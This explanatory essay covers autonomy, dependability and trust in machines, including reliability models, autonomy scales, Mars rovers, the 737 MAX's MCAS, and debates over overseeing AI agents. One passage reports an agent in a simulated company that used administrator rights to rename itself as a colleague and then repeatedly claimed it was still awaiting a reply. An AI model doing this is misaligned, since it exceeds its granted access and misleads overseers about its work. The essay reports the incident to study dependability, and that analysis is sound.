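# Autonomy and dependability in machines: whether machines that act on their own can be relied on and trusted

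## What autonomy, reliability, dependability and trust mean

An autonomous machine pursues goals without a person directing each step, and it adjusts what it does when its surroundings change. Spacecraft far from Earth work this way for part of their missions. Drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots and AI agents also work this way, to differing degrees. AI agents are programs built on a language model that plan and take actions through software tools. Engineers build autonomous machines to save labour, to keep people out of danger, or to work in places where a remote operator's commands would arrive too late. People who hand a task to an autonomous machine give up some control over how it does the task. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the machine more dependable and whether people are right to trust it.

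Debates about autonomous machines often treat three questions as one. The first is whether a machine with more autonomy fails more often, less often or in different ways. The second is how much anyone can show about those failures before the machine goes into use. The third is how autonomy changes people's willingness to rely on the machine. A single change can affect the three answers differently. For example, a carmaker might send new software to its driverless cars overnight. The new version may cause fewer crashes than the old one, but the company gathered its test results on the old version, so it can now show less about the car than it could before. The passengers, who have noticed nothing, trust the car as much as before.

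### Reliability and dependability

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require for a stated time under stated conditions. The simplest mathematical model of it assumes that a working system is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any hour before. Call this constant failure rate λ, and let R(t) be the probability that the system is still working after t hours. In a short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the surviving systems fails, so dR/dt = −λR. Every system works at the start, which makes R(0) = 1, and the solution is

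R(t) = exp(−λt)

A delivery robot that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a failure rate λ of 0.0001 per hour. Its chance of getting through a ten-hour day without a failure is exp(−0.001), or 99.9%. The chance falls to 90.5% over 1,000 hours and to 37% over 10,000 hours, the robot's average time to failure. *Dependability foundations*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a much lower failure rate, 10⁻⁹, as a design target in avionics. If this rate is per hour, it means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running.

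The words "under stated conditions" matter a great deal for autonomous machines because their software fails when an input reaches a flaw in the code, rather than by wearing out as a bearing does. A program's failure rate, λ, therefore depends on how often its surroundings produce such inputs. A robot with an excellent record in a warehouse will have a different λ in the street, and nobody knows that λ when the robot is first used there.

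People want other things from a machine besides reliability. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), group these under the wider heading of dependability, which has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
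- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repairs and modifications

Security overlaps with this list and adds confidentiality. A system can do well on one attribute and badly on another. A server that crashes every hour and restarts in a hundredth of a second is available almost all the time, but it can never run a two-hour computation without interruption. Some attributes also conflict. A driverless car that pulls over whenever its sensors disagree may be very safe but so seldom ready to drive that it is useless to its passengers.

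Customers can also ask for too much dependability. The Advanced Automation System was meant to replace the ageing computers of US air traffic control, and its original requirements allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues use the case to illustrate how an unjustifiably high requirement raises costs and may cause a project to fail. They put the waste from the system's failed development at $1.5 billion.

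Their general definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Every real system fails sometimes, so they add a second definition that can serve as a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and Sifakis and Harel (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that this makes dependability a matter of degree, whereas a program either meets a well-defined specification or does not.

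The 2004 taxonomy also distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", words that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that results. Suppose a programmer writes a routine for a driverless car that fills in a speed limit of 80 wherever the map has none. She means kilometres an hour, but the rest of the program treats the number as miles an hour. This mismatch is a fault, and it may stay dormant through years of driving on well-mapped roads. It becomes active when the car turns on to a road with no recorded limit and the routine runs. The car's memory then holds the error, a wrong limit of 80 miles an hour (about 129 kilometres an hour).

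The error may do no harm if heavy traffic keeps the car slow, or if a camera reads a roadside sign and overwrites the number. On an empty road with no signs, the car speeds, and this is the failure. The chain can then begin again, because the failure of one system acts as a fault for any other system that depends on it, such as a lorry that follows the car automatically.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is for, not against its written specification. A car can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification leaves something out. Such omissions are a bigger danger on a city street than in a factory cell, because far more situations can arise on a street. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that only rare combinations of internal state and outside requests activate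 them, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. A machine can therefore run for a long time without failing and still contain many faults.

Engineers can deal with faults in four ways: prevent them, tolerate them (by building the system so that a fault does not lead to a failure), remove them, or forecast how many remain and what they will do. Prevention and tolerance improve the system's service, while removal and forecasting mainly justify confidence in it. A team that does the first two well and the last two badly can build a dependable machine without being able to show that it is dependable.

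### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a machine or its makers, and the machine may or may not deserve it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the machine and the people behind it that make trust deserved. Reliance is acting on the expectation that the machine will perform, whether or not one trusts it. For example, a person who is afraid of lifts but takes one every morning relies on it without trusting it.

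Engineers often use these words differently. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's failures would damage A's dependability, and A trusts B if someone has judged that level of dependence acceptable. That judgement may be made without thought, or even unwillingly if A has no alternative. Trust in this sense is closer to reliance than to an attitude. Its practical advantage is that an observer can measure it by how far A lacks any means of coping with B's failures, without asking anyone how they feel. By this definition, a driverless car with no steering wheel or brake pedal places a great deal of trust in its software, even if all its passengers are afraid.

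Engineers' definitions of trustworthiness are similarly narrow. For Sifakis and Harel, a system is trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. This is nearly the same as dependability, and the 2004 taxonomy treats the two concepts as essentially equivalent in their goals. Neither definition covers the honesty or motives of the company that makes the machine, which a customer may care about just as much. Psychologists study what leads people to trust machines, and philosophers dispute whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust.

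### Automation and autonomy

Few people would call a thermostat autonomous, even though it runs without anyone's help. Sifakis and Harel try to explain why by defining autonomy as an agent's ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. They divide this ability into five functions, and their main example is a self-driving car.

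Perception turns camera images and other signals into recognised objects, such as three cars, a pedestrian and a traffic light, each with a position and a speed. Reflection builds and updates a model of the scene from these objects, including what each might do next. Goal management chooses from a set of goals that the designers defined beforehand, selecting ones that are compatible in the present situation. These range from short-term goals, such as avoiding a collision, to longer ones, such as overtaking another vehicle or finishing the journey. Planning works out the braking, acceleration and steering commands that will achieve the selected goals. Knowledge management stores facts for the other functions to use, such as the maximum speed of a particular type of car, and adds to them when the car encounters something new. The cycle may repeat about every tenth of a second, and a journey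 can take hundreds of thousands of cycles.

A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Like a lift, it has no scene to interpret and no conflicting goals to choose between. Sifakis and Harel class both as automated, and argue that engineers cannot get from automated systems to fully autonomous ones by gradually improving existing designs.

Other writers call even simple machines autonomous. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. It notes that engineers first applied the term to the fly-ball governor, which regulated steam engines. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues describe the thermostat as admirably autonomous within its small task. They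 argue that almost any machine can look autonomous if its task is narrow enough, and that no machine or person is competent in every situation. For example, a home thermostat would work poorly as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

The five functions give the more useful boundary for questions of dependability, because they mark roughly the point where designers can no longer list in advance the situations a machine will meet. Engineers cannot test a car in every possible street scene, the way they can test a thermostat at every temperature it will encounter in a house. The warning from the Antarctic example still applies on both sides of that boundary. Every machine has operating conditions, the range of situations for which its makers designed and tested it, and a claim about its autonomy means little until someone states those conditions.

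### Competence and freedom

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the word "autonomy" covers two different things. One is self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, as when someone describes an old man who still lives alone as independent. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can have one without the other, since an owner can give full control to an incompetent machine or tightly restrict a very capable one.

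They set this out in a diagram with self-sufficiency along the bottom and self-directedness up the side. A machine low on both is a burden, because people have to do most of its work and watch it as well. They label the corner with much freedom and little competence over-trust, and the corner with much competence and little freedom under-reliance. They advise designers to add freedom only as competence grows. Even a machine high on both typically poses a problem, because the people around it may not understand what it is doing or be able to predict what it will do next.

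The early Mars rovers are an example of under-reliance. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because a mistake on Mars would have been extremely costly and NASA did not fully trust the more advanced functions, a large team of engineers on Earth directed the rovers in detail.

Whether NASA made a mistake is less clear than the label suggests. The diagram treats a machine's competence as known, but the machine's owners can usually only estimate it. When one error could end a mission that nobody can repair, it may be sensible to allow a machine less freedom than its competence would turn out to justify. In the other corner, owners who give a machine too much freedom often believe, on the evidence available, that it is competent enough. So the balance between competence and freedom depends on both how competent the machine is and how much people can find out about that beforehand.

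### Scales of autonomy

Many writers have tried to put autonomy on a numbered scale. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which dealt with the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out the best-known early scale, with ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces what it is about to do in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the job by itself. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides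 the person should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

The single scale measures at least two things. Up to level 6, the levels differ mainly in who chooses the action, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told about it.

For road vehicles, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 car controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 car controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car does not need the driver to take over within its operating conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on operating conditions. This scale also combines several facts in one number. The step from level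 2 to level 3 moves the job of watching the road from the driver to the car, while the step from 4 to 5 changes only where and when the car can drive. A shuttle on a fixed loop around a university campus and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be level 4.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out a scale that grades a software agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate it with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same at every level, and one request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

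| Level | User's role | How the example agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's views; the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over |
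| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it needs something such as a password or a sign-off on the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row of the table, which shows that its developers choose the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without user involvement. They treat it as separate from capability, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a program that only does arithmetic but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy. This scale is cleaner than the other two because it measures only what the 2013 diagram calls self-directedness.

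### Objections to the scales, and what they are good for

In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the US military to stop using levels of autonomy to guide development. Its task force had reviewed many studies of such levels funded by the Department of Defense, and judged them unhelpful to designers and in some ways harmful. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that a vehicle does not have a single level, because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and machines may share each of them differently from one minute to the next. For example, a drone might follow its route without help while a crew member on the ground decides where to point its camera.

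The board also thought that levels encourage people to see full autonomy as the highest level, although in its view no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It reported that a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft could easily need 170 people to support it. It proposed that designers instead ask which people a function serves, from the vehicle's pilot up to the mission commander, when in the mission it operates, and what the military gives up in exchange for it. For instance, a planning program that finds the best route in well-understood situations may perform badly in unexpected ones.

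Bradshaw and colleagues agree and add their own objections. The most damaging is that the levels do not always form an order. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time, so there is no right answer to whether it is more autonomous than a machine with the opposite profile. They also object that levels equate very different kinds of work, such as reasoning about a problem and physically acting on it, and give engineers little idea of what to build.

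The two verdicts are not independent, since the board's report prompted the later article, which quotes it at length. The board's conclusion is the judgement of an experienced panel, which did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. The logical objection about ordering does not depend on such a comparison. It counts against any scale that mixes competence with freedom, but has less force against a scale that measures only one of them.

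The board mostly objected to using the scales as roadmaps, where each level is a milestone on the way to the next. It said that people who used Sheridan's levels this way had misread them, because he meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. The scales still work for that purpose. For example, "level 5 for navigation, level 2 for choosing targets" clearly describes a drone, as long as nobody adds the numbers up. The SAE levels similarly show who must watch the road in a car, which a driver needs to know. None of the scales gives a failure rate, and a higher level is not evidence of a better machine.

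Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could use the levels to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate. To help assign levels, they propose "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required score, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

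That procedure does not quite fit their own definition. An agent that passes every task alone gets level 5, so the level largely reflects its competence. An agent that never asks for or accepts help and gets things wrong cannot earn level 5 this way, even though its developers gave it complete freedom. That agent belongs in the over-trust corner of the 2013 diagram and is the one a certifying body would most want to identify. To find it, the evaluators would have to record separately how well the agent performs without help and how much its developers allow it to do without asking.

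## Arguments that autonomy makes machines more or less dependable

People who say that autonomy makes machines less dependable usually have in mind a machine that nobody supervises (self-directedness, in the terms of the 2013 diagram), while those who say it makes them more dependable usually have in mind a machine that can cope with more by itself (self-sufficiency). They can therefore both be right about the same machine, though each side's argument also has a gap.

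### The argument that autonomy lowers dependability

One argument is that an autonomous machine is less dependable than one that follows a fixed procedure under supervision. The autonomous machine will meet situations that nobody listed in advance and for which nobody specified a response. When it does the wrong thing, no person is there to catch the error before it has consequences.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run that fits all three premises. An AI agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, over the office chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights on the chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting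 for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. A designer would be unlikely to list this situation beforehand, and nobody was watching who could have pointed out the mistake.

The first premise has the most support. Sifakis and Harel point out that traditional risk analysis assumes engineers can analyze every cause of danger at the design stage and build in a countermeasure for each. They consider this unrealistic for a machine in a complex environment. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue that people want AI agents that can do many kinds of work without step-by-step instructions, and that nobody can list every sequence of actions such an agent might take.

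The second premise is only partly true. Designers cannot specify a response to every situation, but they can specify goals and limits that apply in all of them. For example, a rule that a driverless car must not hit large objects applies to a sofa falling off a van, even if the designers never foresaw that event. The rule helps only if the software recognises the sofa as a large object and the car can avoid it without swerving into oncoming traffic. Designers often do not learn how well a general instruction works in a strange situation until that situation arises.

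The third premise is about what people allow the machine to do. If its owners remove a supervisor, every error she would have caught has consequences. The loss of dependability depends on how many errors she would have caught, which may be few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that machines sometimes make decisions too quickly for a person to check, and that people who do check often trust the machine more than they should.

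Together, the premises imply that people cannot establish in advance how the machine will behave. To conclude that it will also fail more often, we need a further premise, that the machine handles unlisted situations worse than whoever or whatever would otherwise have handled them. Suppose a harbour authority replaces a ferry's captain with a self-steering system. Nobody can say for certain what the system will do when a kayak appears in thick fog, but the same was true of the captain. The change may make the ferry safer or more dangerous.

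So the argument moves from "not shown to be dependable" to "not dependable". This is easy to miss because the 2004 taxonomy defines dependability in two ways. The first definition requires justified trust, so a ferry without evidence of its dependability does not meet it, however well the ferry would run. The second requires only that failures stay within acceptable limits, which the ferry might achieve without anyone knowing. Someone who starts from missing evidence and ends by predicting accidents has switched from the first definition to the second.

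Missing evidence can still be a good reason for the harbour authority to wait, since a failure could drown 200 passengers.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous AI agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI agents. The paper grades agents by how much control over a program passes from people to the AI model. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which software tool to use and with what inputs. At the fourth, called a multi-step agent, it also decides what to do next and whether to carry on. At the highest level, called fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code.

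To find out how risk changes with the level of autonomy, they collected statements about agents from research papers, marketing material, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how giving the model more control affects each one. The effect could be good or bad for some values, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user, but they found that risks to safety, security and privacy grew with autonomy. Steps that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and small inaccuracies can build up over a long task. Developers can limit the damage at the lower levels because they control which code the agent can use, but they lose that control once the agent writes its own.

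"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and it favors semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. It cites a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

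The analysis carefully reviews what others have written about agents, but it contains no failure rates for agents at any level of autonomy. Its argument that risk rises with autonomy shows that more kinds of harm become possible, but not how often any of them happens. The false alarm is good evidence for keeping a human veto over an irreversible decision. However, people discovered that error by checking an independent source of information, and engineers can build the same check into a machine.

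Other writers define full autonomy differently. Feng and colleagues, who cite the paper, separate autonomy from "agency", which depends on the actions an agent's tools allow. An agent that can write and run any code but asks permission each time has a lot of agency and little autonomy. On this view, the top level of the 2025 scale mainly measures agency. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition of full autonomy also requires that the agent can run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that runs its code inside a sandbox, an environment with no access to outside systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar ban but defines a fully autonomous AI system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Either proposed ban could therefore prohibit an agent that the other allows.

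Mitchell and colleagues also consider the views of people who want full autonomy. Some think it would help scientists understand human intelligence, or would make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over any such system. They say little about how much of the hoped-for benefit would remain under that control.

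Mitchell and Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, later raised a more awkward problem for it. In their 2026 paper with Passi, they argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. If so, the semi-autonomous agents recommended in 2025 would be less safe than they look, because the human control that distinguishes them weakens with use. All three want developers and employers to design oversight around the limits of human attention, not to give it up.

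### The argument that autonomy raises dependability

The opposite argument is that autonomy makes machines more dependable by removing human failings. People get tired, drunk and distracted, and they take a second or more to react to a surprise. A machine has none of these weaknesses, and it can act in places that no person could reach in time. This is true of some machines, but autonomy makes them more dependable only if it doesn't introduce new failures that outweigh the ones it removes.

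Carmakers and US officials have often said that human error causes 94% of road crashes, which would imply that driverless cars could prevent nearly all of them. The number comes from a 2015 summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Its investigators had studied 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned each one a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. In an estimated 94% of crashes, that reason lay with a driver.

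The summary states that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend with a worn surface, the investigators would probably record a driver error, although better lighting or a better surface might have prevented the crash. The 2% of crashes they attributed to vehicles and the 2% they attributed to the surroundings therefore do not measure how much cars and roads contribute.

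Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, driverless cars would not necessarily prevent that many. In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reexamined the same crashes and estimated that about a third resulted purely from drivers failing to perceive a hazard or being incapacitated, for example by falling asleep. Driverless cars with good sensors should prevent these. Many of the rest involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and a driverless car would avoid them only if its designers made it put safety ahead of journey time. Neither estimate includes crashes that a driverless car would cause and a human driver would not, which can be identified only from the crash records of driverless cars.

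### Why replacing a person creates new failures

Bradshaw and colleagues describe research on the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, the people around the machine get new tasks, such as setting it up, watching it and taking over when it stops. For example, a hospital that automates its drug orders no longer risks a pharmacist misreading a doctor's handwriting, but the doctor now picks the patient's name from a list on a screen and may click the name above or below it.

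Machines also tend to fail together. A flaw in a software release affects every car that runs it, whereas a driver's misjudgement affects one car. A fleet could therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers in an average year but many more on its worst day.

Owners can avoid some of these problems by using a machine to check a person's work instead of replacing the person. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that tests which score an AI agent alone miss this possible benefit. Suppose a laboratory technician overlooks 10% of hazards and a program overlooks 30%. If the laboratory replaces the technician with the program, it misses three times as many hazards. If it uses both, it misses a hazard only when both overlook it, which happens 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.3) if their errors are independent.

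Radpour recognises that independence is hard to achieve. If the program overlooks everything that the technician overlooks, the laboratory still misses 10%. If the technician stops looking because the program is there, the share missed rises towards 30%. The same program could therefore make the laboratory three times safer or three times more dangerous, depending on how people use it and react to it.

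### What planetary rovers show

Spacecraft provide the best evidence that machines can help where people cannot. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Bradshaw and colleagues mention Remote Agent, a NASA control system for distant spacecraft. Its engineers designed it to work without people because such delays would prevent a timely response to urgent problems. In February 2021 the Perseverance rover took about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere, but its signals needed about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have helped. The rover compared camera images with a stored map and steered itself to a safe spot.

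Rovers drive themselves more than they used to. NASA engineers reported in 2023 that Perseverance used its own navigation software to assess 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. The early rovers, which NASA directed in detail, travelled much more slowly.

These successes show that an autonomous machine can do better than one that must wait for instructions, but there was no person on the spot to compare it with. Autonomy can also make a failure in space impossible to recover from. In 2016 a sensor on Schiaparelli, a European Mars lander, gave a false reading of the craft's rotation for about a second. This led the computer to calculate that the lander was already below the surface. It detached the parachute about 3.7 kilometres up, and the lander crashed.

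Recovery has also often depended on people. In January 2004 a memory fault made the Spirit rover restart repeatedly. Engineers on Earth worked out the cause and commanded the rover to start up without the faulty memory, and it worked for another six years. Its automatic responses had kept it from failing completely before the engineers could help. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that rovers, like nearly all the most challenging autonomous systems of the time, had experts in crucial roles.

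A rover also has the advantage that it can usually stop and wait when it is unsure what to do. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot do this safely, and an aircraft in flight cannot do it at all. The record of rovers is therefore a poor guide to the dependability of machines that must keep moving.

### How length and self-correction pull in opposite directions

Suppose a machine must complete 100 steps, all of them necessary, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, its chance of finishing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it also detects and corrects 90% of its errors, each step has only a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of staying wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. The table shows the results for other correction rates and for a task ten times as long.

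| Errors the machine corrects | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

People describe both a move down the table and a move to the right as an increase in autonomy. Reliability rises down the table because the machine corrects more of its own errors, but it falls to the right because the machine works for longer without anyone checking it. A machine that corrects nine errors in ten can work unsupervised for ten times as long as before at the same risk. If its owners let it run that much longer, its reliability returns to 37%.

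The calculation assumes that the machine corrects an error immediately or never. Wang and colleagues describe a more realistic model, in which an error can linger. At each step, a run that is going well has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing beyond repair and some chance, r, of recovering. If r is zero, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If r is 25%, recovery is five times as likely as failure at each step, so five errors in six end in recovery and about 60% of runs survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the speed of recovery matters.

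AI agents may correct fewer than nine in ten of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that do long tasks, discusses a 2025 study of how well language models correct their own errors without outside help. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, corrected 26.8% of its errors, and the strongest corrected only 16.7%. At those rates, the 100-step task would succeed 48% and 43% of the time. These were old models, and they lacked the feedback that an agent gets when, for instance, a program it has written fails to run. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, compared transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, but agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

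Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that when agents fail to correct an error, the evidence is usually available but they don't act on it. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't show how often agents correct themselves.

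Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a long task, as the calculation assumes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk explained METR's results fairly well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord took the constant risk as a sign that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. By 2026 he had concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on, which would make long unsupervised runs less dangerous than the table suggests.

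Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Ord's later conclusion does not follow from a curve of success against task length. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. An agent's chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of length on the hard tasks and with every 100 minutes on the easy ones. Its average success rate is 50% at about 26 minutes. If every task carried the same constant risk, the rate would fall to 25% at 52 minutes, but it does not fall that far until 100 minutes, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. The agent seems to become safer as it works, although its risk stays constant throughout each task. To distinguish a falling risk from a mix of hard and easy tasks, Zhao proposes running the same tasks repeatedly and measuring how often two runs of a task both succeed.

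### Two aircraft systems that can override pilots

In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground, the system rolls it level, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had blacked out in a hard turn.

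The Boeing 737 MAX's large engines tended to push its nose up when it was already climbing steeply. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. To determine when to act, it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

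MCAS acted when it should not have because it relied on a single sensor. This was a serious flaw, and most accounts blame it. The aircraft carried a second sensor of the same kind, and Boeing later changed the software to compare the two. But several other decisions turned the error into a crash. MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so a single false reading caused one push after another. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem as a familiar kind of fault and switch off the motor that moved the tail. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not considering how pilots would cope when several other alarms went off at the same time. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

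The F-16's engineers thought harder about what would happen if their system acted by mistake. They ranked their requirements, with doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system checks its own data and disengages if they look unreliable, and the pilot can override it. A mistake is also less dangerous in the F-16, because an unnecessary pull-up normally takes the aircraft away from the ground for a few seconds, whereas MCAS pushed aircraft towards the ground soon after take-off, when they had little height to lose.

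The difference arose mainly because MCAS had far more power over the aircraft than its information justified, which puts it in the over-trust corner of the 2013 diagram. The amount of autonomy does not explain the difference. Both systems could act without asking the pilot, and the F-16's system is closer to being autonomous by Sifakis and Harel's definition, because it models its surroundings and predicts what will happen, while MCAS applied a fairly simple rule to a few readings.

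Two cases cannot prove a general rule, especially when people picked them because their outcomes were already known. The records are also hard to compare, because flight data show when the F-16's system saves a pilot, but nobody can count the times MCAS may have helped a pilot avoid a stall.

### Matching trustworthiness to the task

SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* reports that Joseph Sifakis proposed a way to decide which tasks to give to machines in a lecture in September 2019. He compared the trustworthiness of the system, in the engineers' sense of the word, with the criticality of the task, which depends on how severe the effects of an error would be. The more critical a task is, the more trustworthy a machine must be before people hand the task over to it.

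One way to judge whether a machine is dependable enough is to multiply the chance of a failure by the harm it would do. Suppose a courier's software sends one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong address, at a cost of £20 each time. The average loss is 2p a parcel. If a failure of a hospital's radiotherapy machine would do £2 million of harm, the machine can fail only once in 100 million treatments to keep the average loss at 2p a treatment. So software that is good enough for the courier may be unsuitable for the hospital, even if it is equally autonomous in both.

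The rule needs an estimate of trustworthiness, and Sifakis thought makers of driverless cars were not producing good estimates. He complained that they relied on machine-learning systems whose workings nobody could inspect and treated millions of miles without an accident as enough evidence of safety. They could also certify their own cars and change critical software with monthly updates. He contrasted this with the aerospace and rail industries, which design safety in from the start.

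MCAS weakens that contrast because it came from the aerospace industry. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and strict procedures did not help when the people applying them misjudged how critical the system was. Boeing's safety assessment had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as less than catastrophic, which is partly why the company considered one sensor enough.

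Later guidance on AI agents adds a way to apply the rule over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers base the amount of human oversight for each action on its risk and whether it can be reversed. Developers can then relax the requirement for approval as an agent demonstrates its reliability. They might let an agent file documents without asking long before they let it delete them. This works best for frequent tasks in which mistakes do little harm, because a good record then builds up quickly. Filing 10,000 documents correctly shows little about how an agent would behave the first time it has to decide whether to shut down a power station.

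Sifakis also observed that people forgive a serious accident less readily if a machine caused it than if a person did. They may therefore demand that a machine be more trustworthy than the person it replaces. Suppose driverless cars had half as many fatal crashes as human drivers, but the public would not accept them until they had a tenth as many. People would keep dying in crashes that the cars could have prevented while manufacturers improved them.

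## How human supervision changes as machines do more

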